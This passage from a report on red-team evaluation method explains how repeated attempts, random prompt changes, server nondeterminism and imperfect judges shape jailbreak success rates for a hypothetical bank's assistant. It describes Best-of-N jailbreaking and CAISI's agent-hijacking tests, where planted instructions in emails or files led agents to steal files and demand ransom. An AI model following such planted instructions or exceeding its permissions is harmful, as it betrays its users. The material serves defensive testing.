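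They then tried repetition without any attack method. They took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the best method reached 88% on that model and most stayed below 60%, with about 50 attempts each.

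The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that many of the 160 prompts were not really harmful, and an attacker usually can't set the temperature of somebody else's assistant. Even so, a tester should check what 50 plain requests would have achieved before attributing a high any-of-50 rate to a clever attack.

### How success grows with persistence

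In the best-known experiment on repeated attacks, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, making small random changes before every attempt and stopping when one succeeded. People reviewed the responses that the automated judge had flagged. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt with an unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. With the random changes, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000.

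On three leading models, 500 randomly altered attempts per request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 unaltered ones. Two any-of-500 rates may therefore differ only because one tester varied the prompt and the other did not. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time.

As the number of attempts N grew, the any-of-N rate roughly followed a power law,

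−log(rate) = a N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Once the attack has succeeded on most goals, the left-hand side is close to the share of goals that still resist. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts that share by about the same factor.

This is much slower than the formula for a single goal would suggest, since (1 − p)ᵏ shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially on each individual maths problem or jailbreaking prompt, and that the power law appeared only in the average. The average improves more slowly because attacks succeed on the easy goals first, so the goals left after many attempts are increasingly hard. How fast the average success rate rises depends on how many goals have a very small chance of success, and a test with few attempts per goal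 provides little information about those.

Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in these experiments, so the percentages say little about current systems, though the arithmetic still holds.

### Forecasts from small tests

Few auditors will see a test with 10,000 attempts per goal, so several groups have tried to forecast the any-of-k rate from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the rate at 10,000. Their text forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable, so a safety claim based on them would understate the risk.

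Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The lines sometimes led to predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model to the raw counts for each goal, and they spend most of their attempts on the goals with the fewest successes. For a large k it makes no difference whether an easy goal succeeds 25% or 75% of the time, but it matters a great deal whether a hard one succeeds once in 1,000 attempts or never. (A bank that sampled this way could no longer divide total successes by total responses to get its one-shot rate, because the hard goals would be over-represented.)

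They compared forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts with records of 10,000 attempts per problem, and their own forecasts were the most accurate. But 10,000 attempts are too few to measure a success rate much below one in 10,000, so the records can't be used to check forecasts for much larger numbers of attempts.

The same kind of model gives a simple forecasting rule in Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. If F(n) is the share of goals with no success after n attempts, then

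F(N) ≈ F(n) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted beta distribution and is small when many goals have almost no chance of success. In the bank's second pattern, α is 0.27 and half the goals still resist after 100 attempts. Multiplying 50% by (100/1,000)^0.27 leaves 27% after 1,000, which matches the 73% success rate in the table.

Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per goal to forecast how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that treats observed rates as true ones. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, the worst by six points.

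Their results also show that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did better than another on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75% of goals and the other on 93%. A tester who compared only first-attempt success rates would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat from a persistent attacker.

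Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that a fixed power law exists. The exponent of such a law should stay constant, but in Biroli's data it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Resistance therefore fell faster than a power law fitted to the early attempts would predict, which may be why the earlier forecasts tended to be too low.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the finite length of the list of goals. By the end of the curve, only the hardest goal still matters, and a single goal's failure rate declines exponentially. That part of the curve therefore reflects one goal more than it reflects the model.

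Biroli's forecasts from 100 variants of each prompt matched the results at 10,000 variants well and were more accurate than those from Feng's method. However, fitting them took 300 responses to every variant, or 30,000 per prompt, three times the 10,000 used to check them. The experiments used small open models, and most altered the prompt's internal numerical form, which an outsider can't do with a bank's assistant.

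The level of the curve also depended heavily on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of responses as harmful, while another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. Human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags. Repeating an attack makes at least one false flag more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a perfectly safe system will appear to have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 1,000 attempts.

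Anthropic researchers and others asked a related question: when a great many different messages reach a model once each, how likely is it that at least one produces a forbidden response? If message i has probability pᵢ of doing so, the answer for n messages is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 messages each have a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but a test of 1,000 such messages would almost certainly find nothing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate the risk in a larger set by measuring each message's probability of success instead of just recording whether it succeeded. They fit a line relating the probabilities of the ten riskiest messages to their rank, then extend it to estimate how risky the worst message in a much larger set would be.

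For most of this work, they computed the probability of a specific harmful reply from the model's word probabilities, which many commercial customers can't see. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated the probabilities by sampling at least 100 replies to each message. They then predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the worst message would succeed more than half the time.

| Forecast | Data used | Checked against | Accuracy |
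|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues (text) | 1,000 attempts per goal | 10,000 attempts | 4.4 points off on average |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 attempts per goal | 1,000 attempts | 1.7 points off on average |
| Biroli | 100 variants per goal, 300 responses each | 10,000 variants, one response each | Share of resisting goals off by a factor of about 1.2 |
| Jones and colleagues (misuse) | 900 messages | 90,000 messages | Within a factor of ten in 86% of forecasts |

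An auditor could reasonably accept a tenfold extrapolation of the kind Feng and colleagues tested, provided the bank had made 100 attempts per goal rather than five. The longer forecasts are better for deciding where to test next. If a forecast of 1% may be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 10%, on either side of a 5% pass mark. Jones and colleagues checked their method across three orders of magnitude at most, well short of the billions of messages a popular model receives.

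### Attackers who learn from failure

All these forecasts assume that a failed attempt does not affect the next one. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, suggest how much that assumption can leave out. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, concerns AI agents that read emails, files and websites for a user. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in that material to make the agent do something harmful.

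The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. The strongest attack from an existing public collection succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

CAISI measured the effect of repetition separately by choosing five hijacking tasks and attempting each attack 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger up to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had had the same 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would have been almost certain to succeed. The increase was smaller because the 57% is again an average over attacks that worked readily and attacks that kept failing. With only five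 tasks, the 80% is a poor estimate for hijacking in general, and CAISI recommends looking at each task's rate separately because the harm differs so much between them.

### What a reported rate has to include

Two attack success rates can be compared only if both come with the number of attempts per goal and an explanation of how the tester combined those attempts into one figure. A label such as "Top-1" isn't enough, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use it for at least two different calculations. Suppose the bank tries 50 wordings on each of its 200 goals, and each wording works on four goals, with no overlap between wordings. One version of the Top-1 rate counts every goal that at least one wording achieves, which gives 100%. The other is the success rate of the best single wording, which is four goals out of 200, or 2%.

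The report should also state whether the prompt varied between attempts and whether testers could learn from earlier failures. Ideally, it should give the number of attempts and successes for every goal. Readers can then calculate the any-of-k rate for any k up to the number of attempts made, and compare two tests with different numbers of attempts at the same k. Without this detail, readers often cannot correct a flawed comparison later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing records were not enough to redo the comparison.

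The bank still has to choose a k that matches its attackers, and none of these experiments measured how many attempts real attackers make. Cost is unlikely to stop them early. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues could run their attack on GPT-4o for $9 with a limit of 100 attempts, and it succeeded on half the requests. In a public hijacking contest that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 600 per participant. But contestants expect to make many attempts, while a thief might give up after three or write a program that keeps trying indefinitely.

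The bank could search its logs for customers who keep rephrasing a refused request, though an attacker with 20 accounts would look like 20 customers. It could also lock an account after, say, ten suspicious conversations and report the any-of-10 rate. An auditor would then need evidence that the lock works and that new accounts are hard to open.

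## Experiments that run the same test again

An auditor who doubts the bank's 3% could send the same 200 prompts again, five times each, to see whether the result repeats. The auditor first has to decide whether "the same result" means identical text, the same verdict on each goal, or a consistent overall rate.

A test can be reproducible in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose each of the 200 goals has a 3% chance of success on each attempt, and a goal counts as met if any of its five attempts succeeds. Each run would meet about 28 goals, but two runs would have only about four of them in common, so the rate would be reproducible but the list of goals met would not. If six goals always succeeded and the rest never did, both the rate and the list would be reproducible, even if no two responses matched word for word.

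### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

A tester who wants identical text would probably start by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of this setting on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company's engineers asked the model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

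The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to get the probability of each word. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on how many requests are in the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two processors and a sum of four numbers. If one request is alone in the batch, the software splits its sum between the processors, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor takes whole sums and adds the numbers from left to right. The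 same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

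Yuan and colleagues attributed the variation to the order in which parallel calculations finish. Thinking Machines Lab disagreed, because repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same numbers every time. Its engineers concluded that identical batches give identical answers, and that answers vary because the batch varies. The bank cannot control the batch, since the rest of it consists of other companies' requests.

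Hardware can also affect scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one model's score on a 30-question maths test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits, the score was the same on all 12.

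### What identical text costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with *batch-invariant* software, which adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, another widely used server program. In normal mode, 50 trials of the same request produced as many as 18 different outputs, while every test in deterministic mode produced only one distinct output.

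Deterministic serving is slower. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with ordinary software, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server could produce. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer also slowed down the ten others in its batch, and the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

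Newer methods add less delay. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size with dummy requests while the model generates text, so that the faster ordinary software always adds numbers in the same order. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 32.6 with their method. It guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia processors, but only for the model's main matrix calculations.

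A supplier could therefore offer auditors a repeatable mode, and the cost is falling. Unless it does, the bank can't promise anyone identical text.

### How often the verdict changes

When a model's refusal changes wording between runs, it usually remains a refusal. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models at temperature zero in batches of different sizes. An automatic scorer's verdict changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals. Across a wider set of 15 models, the rate under automatic scoring ranged from zero to 2.39%.

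To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts that had looked unstable. Ordinary software changed 22 verdicts, while batch-invariant software changed no verdicts or output texts. This is good evidence that batching caused these particular changes, though it comes from small models on one type of server.

Random word choice has a larger effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four modest-sized open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label.

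| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Larsen's figures for temperature zero are far higher than Kadadekar's, partly because Larsen used three labels and more runs. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average for all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave different labels to identical responses in nine of those sets.

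Running a prompt more times also makes mixed verdicts more likely. A prompt that succeeds 3% of the time has a 14% chance of producing mixed verdicts in five runs and a 46% chance in 20, so a published share of unstable prompts means little unless the number of runs is reported too.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because the majority label from three matched the majority label from all 20 for 95% of requests to Llama. That is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but the bank's testers need to find occasional failures. A majority vote would record a prompt as safe even if it leaks a balance once in five attempts.

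Software agents show the same inconsistency on ordinary work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gave an agent that operates a computer ten tries at each task. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, including simulated customer service. They scored the consistency of each task as

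(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The averages were low for all the models, including some released in 2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This measure suits tasks that an agent completes about half the time. It would be of little use for the bank's test. Nearly every attempt failed, so the score would be between 0.90 and 1 no matter how the 30 successes were spread across the goals.

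Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same group as that study, responds to NIST's draft guidance on testing language models. The draft presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the comment argues that evaluators should have to repeat each task. It points out that two models with the same average can fail in different ways. If the bank's assistant always fails on the same six goals, the bank can investigate those six. If it fails on different goals in each run, the bank has no short list to fix and may need a general safeguard, such as an identity check outside the model. The comment therefore asks evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs, as well as the average.

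### What changed between two runs

When two runs of the bank's test give different results, the likely cause is random word choice, rounding, an update by the model's supplier, or a change in the bank's own instructions and tools. Each of the common remedies deals with only some of these causes.

| Source of change | Fixed seed | Pinned model version | Local copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word choice | Mostly removes it | No effect | Removes it only with a fixed seed or temperature zero |
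| Rounding | No effect | No effect | Removes it only with the same hardware and batch-invariant software |
| Update by the supplier | No effect | Prevents a change of model, but not every change to the servers | Removes it |
| New instructions or tools | No effect | No effect | Removes it only if the tester freezes them too |

A seed fixes the random draws, but rounding can still shift the probabilities the software draws from. On a shared server, a request may also move to a different place in the batch and receive a different random number. Software can prevent this by tying the random numbers to the request, as Zhao and colleagues' software does. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both the seed and the system fingerprint match.

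Pinning means asking the supplier for a particular dated version of a model. This stops the supplier from substituting a newer version, but the servers that run the model can still change. OpenAI says it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. If the supplier offers no fingerprint to reveal such changes, the bank can check for them by regularly replaying a few attacks that succeed about half the time. An attack with a 60% success rate has only a 0.01% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten refusals would be strong evidence that something had changed. A prompt that succeeds only 3% of the time would be a poor detector. Replaying old attacks also can't show whether an update has made new ones possible.

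A local copy gives the tester the most control, but the bank can't download a commercial model that its supplier keeps private. Even with an open model, the test can change without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. When their runs extended past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers on different processors. The differences seemed to come from the hardware, but the answers matched once they held the date constant.

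The bank's assistant probably receives the date too, along with customer records from a database. Rabanser and colleagues reordered data fields and renamed tool settings, and most models handled these changes well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for many of them. A small edit to the bank's system prompt could therefore matter more than a change to its database format.

### How to test whether two rates agree

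Suppose a second run of the bank's test produces 41 successes, compared with 30 in the first. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates is

p̂₂ − p̂₁ ± 1.96 √( p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂ )

The observed rise is 1.1 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 2.7. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time.

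But the interval also includes a rise of 2.5 points, which would take the assistant from 3% to 5.5% and past the bank's 5% limit. The two runs failed to show a change, but they don't prove there wasn't one. With only 200 independent responses in each run, even a jump from 6 successes to 12 would not be significant. If a non-significant difference counted as agreement, collecting less data would make agreement easier to get.

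Kadadekar handles this problem well. In one experiment, Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affect refusals and found no significant overall effect. Kadadekar reports that the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, and does not claim that the effect is zero. For the bank, a 4.7-point change would be the difference between 3% and 7.7%.

To show agreement, the bank has to decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, say two points, and then rule out anything larger. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. The usual version replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.645, which gives a 90% interval, and requires the whole interval to lie within two points of zero. With 30 and 41 successes, the interval is −0.3 to 2.5 points, so the runs don't meet the standard. With 30 and 32, it is −1.1 to 1.5, and the bank can say that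 the rates agree to within two points. With a tolerance of one point, the bank would need about 5,000 independent responses in each run for an 80% chance of showing agreement, even if nothing had changed.

The auditor should also compare the runs goal by goal. Suppose all the successes in both runs came from the same ten goals, with 30 successes in 50 attempts in the first run and 41 in 50 in the second. The success rate on those goals rose by 22 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 39, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the same totals were spread thinly across 200 goals, the increase would be unremarkable. An auditor who sees only the totals can't tell which happened.

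Two runs are also too few to measure how much the rate varies from week to week. If the supplier changes its servers between runs, the change affects all 1,000 responses in the second run, so a larger second run wouldn't average it out. Several smaller runs on different days would measure that variation better.

### Temperature zero or the customers' settings

Temperature zero makes a verdict easier to repeat. In Larsen's data for Llama, a single response at temperature zero matched the majority of five for 98.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. But a test at temperature zero leaves out the less likely replies, so an attack that works 3% of the time for customers could disappear from the results, and one that works 60% of the time might succeed on every attempt.

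Repeated attempts at temperature zero add little information, because most of them are near-copies. The bank's 1,000 responses might give hardly more information than 200 would. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their use of temperature zero may overstate how reliable agents are. Yuan and colleagues advise researchers with enough resources to use a temperature above zero, run the test several times and report the average with error bars. They recommend 32-bit numbers for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero.

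A tester may also not notice that a model doesn't offer this choice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various companies' models, ignores any temperature a developer sets for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A test script could then record a temperature of zero that never took effect.

The bank should measure its 3% rate at the settings its customers use and, where the supplier allows temperature zero, reserve that setting for tracing faults. If a reply is the same 20 times in a row and then becomes a disclosure after an engineer changes one line of the system prompt, the new line is the first thing to check.

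## Studies of how attack success is judged

Every rate calculated so far depends on the judge that marked 30 of the bank's 1,000 responses as successes for the attacker. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the responses but not for errors in the judge's verdicts. Rerunning the test doesn't correct these errors either, because the same judge will tend to repeat them.

### Four kinds of judge and two kinds of error

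The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can avoid these phrases and still give the attacker nothing useful. The rule would count "Please visit a branch" from the bank's assistant as a successful attack. It would also record a refusal if the assistant wrote "I'm sorry for the wait" and then gave a stranger's balance.

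A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, and it can judge whether an attack succeeded only if those categories match the attack's goal. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tested a classifier that detects toxic language. It flagged three of 1,040 responses and missed all 48 that a human reader counted as successes, because harmful instructions are usually worded politely. A response that leaks a bank balance is usually polite too, so this kind of classifier would likely miss it.

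A general language model can also act as the judge if it receives the request, the response and instructions. With the simplest instructions, the model gives one overall verdict. StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then scores how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Mu ran several such methods on the same model and found that StrongReject and JADES agreed with human reviewers more often than the single-verdict methods did. Human reviewers are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but they are slow and expensive.

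Any of these judges can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge identifies as successful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly labels as successful.

### How judge errors change the rate

If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a test will report on average is

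expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one example, attacks on two systems succeed equally often, 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 76% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 16%, so the expected measured attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. On the second, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the expected measured ASR is 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

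In one cited case, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

If the bank knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the observed success rate of 3% implies a true rate of about 2.2%. If the FPR is instead 3%, the implied true rate is zero, because 1,000 harmless responses would produce about 30 false alarms. When attacks rarely succeed, nearly all the responses are failures, so even a small FPR can account for most of the successes counted.

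Missed successes, by contrast, lower the observed rate. If a judge raised no false alarms but caught only half the real successes, a true rate of 6% would appear as the same 3%, and the bank's claim of a rate below 5% would be false. The bank has much more reason to look for false alarms than for misses, so an auditor should ask about misses first.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly count about ten of the bank's 200 goals as met after five attempts each, and 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates.

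### Eight judges, one set of responses

Before running their experiment, Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on a judge model instead.

They then ran two attacks on two older Llama models, using the 520 AdvBench requests, and gave all 2,080 responses to eight judges. Wan labelled the 1,040 responses from one of the attacks by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 successes and 992 failures. The table gives each judge's error rates, calculated from the published counts, and the ASR it would have reported for each model.

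| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Keyword rule | 85% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 94% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 56% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 27% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, harm score, no criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 79% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
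| GPT-4o, safety score, with criteria | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Accuracy would have hidden most of these differences. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 13 of the 48 successful attacks, yet it judged 92% of the responses correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would have judged 95% correctly.

Two of the classifiers show that the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe occurs in practice. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it missed responses to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, nearly all of them refusals, often of requests for help with bombs or weapons. It had seen the responses without the requests. A researcher who used only the first classifier might have concluded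 that Llama 3 was safer, and one who used only the second that Llama 2 was. The human labels show little difference between them. (The gap under the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.)

Some of the disagreement arises because judges define success differently. One may count an attack as successful if the model did what the attacker requested, another if the output could cause harm. When a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, it has arguably complied, but nobody will be misled. Wan's written criterion depends on the request. For weapons or hacking, a response with steps towards the goal counts as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news has to be plausible enough to do harm. The bank needs a similar rule for responses that invent balances, which comply with the attacker's request without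 disclosing anything.

ASR also depends on the cutoff for success. One GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%.

One person assigned these labels, and another reader might decide some borderline cases differently. The error rates are also uncertain because there were only 48 successes. The best GPT-4o judge caught 39 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 68% to 90% for its TPR.

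### Responses that fool the judge

A judge's error rates also depend on the mix of responses. JADES, the best of Mu's six judges, had an FPR of 5.8% on one set of responses and 3.9% on another. At 3.9%, the bank would expect 39 false alarms from 1,000 harmless responses, more than the 30 successes it observed. But the set that produced the 3.9% rate left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the bank's responses. So the bank can't apply an FPR from a published comparison to its own test.

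*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human reviewers considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing.

That result describes difficult cases, because one judge had already marked every response in the sample as a successful attack. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many successes that judge missed. But the result is a good guide to attacks that generate thousands of responses and keep whichever one the judge flags, because this selects for the judge's mistakes. In one of the comparisons, Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues ran up to 10,000 times per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after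 correction for false alarms.

Adding more model judges may not make the verdicts more accurate. For some kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong. An auditor shouldn't accept a second model's agreement as a substitute for human labels.

The industry consortium MLCommons reports in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that its panel of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the panels tested. MLCommons warns against treating the resulting rates as precise but considers the judges stable enough to grade systems against a fixed reference. Such grading is reasonable only if the judges make similar errors on every system, which wasn't true of the two classifiers above.

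Some of these judgments are unnecessary for software agents, because their actions leave traces. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), reviewers compared judges' verdicts with records of what agents had done, and agreed with 94% of the verdicts in one sample and 98% in another. In every disagreement, the judge had counted an attack as successful although the required effect never happened.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permissions, uses mechanical checks first and a judge only for the remaining cases. If the checks confirm violations in a share m of cases and the judge flags a share q of the rest, the estimated violation rate is m + (1 − m)q. To leave fewer cases to the judge, the bank could check its database to see whether a phone number had changed. It could also plant fictitious customers with known balances and search the responses for those figures.

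### When human graders disagree

How far human labels can be trusted depends on how closely the labellers agree. In one of Mu's two datasets, three people labelled each response as a failure, a partial success or a full success. Their agreement was 0.823, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Even experts can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists shared a rubric with eight factors, but their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that one prioritized safety, another wanted to keep the patient engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. An average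 of their scores wouldn't represent any of these views.

The psychiatrists had a harder task because they rated quality on five-point scales, while Mu's labellers mainly decided whether a model had complied. The bank's goals probably require both kinds of judgement. Reviewers should rarely disagree about whether a response contains a real customer's balance, but may well disagree about whether it gives misleading financial advice.

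*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found no agreed standards for selecting human reviewers or designing their task. Eight of the practitioners interviewed for the study used some human evaluation. One recruited online workers, while others relied on students or collaborators.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a statistical model to find where graders differ. The model predicts each score from which grader gave it and from features of the response, such as its length. It can show, for example, whether an automated judge favours long answers more than people do.

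### Prompts whose answers break no rule

Attack success rates can mislead even when every response is judged correctly, if the prompts don't test what they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They concluded that one prompt clearly sought a response that would break the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

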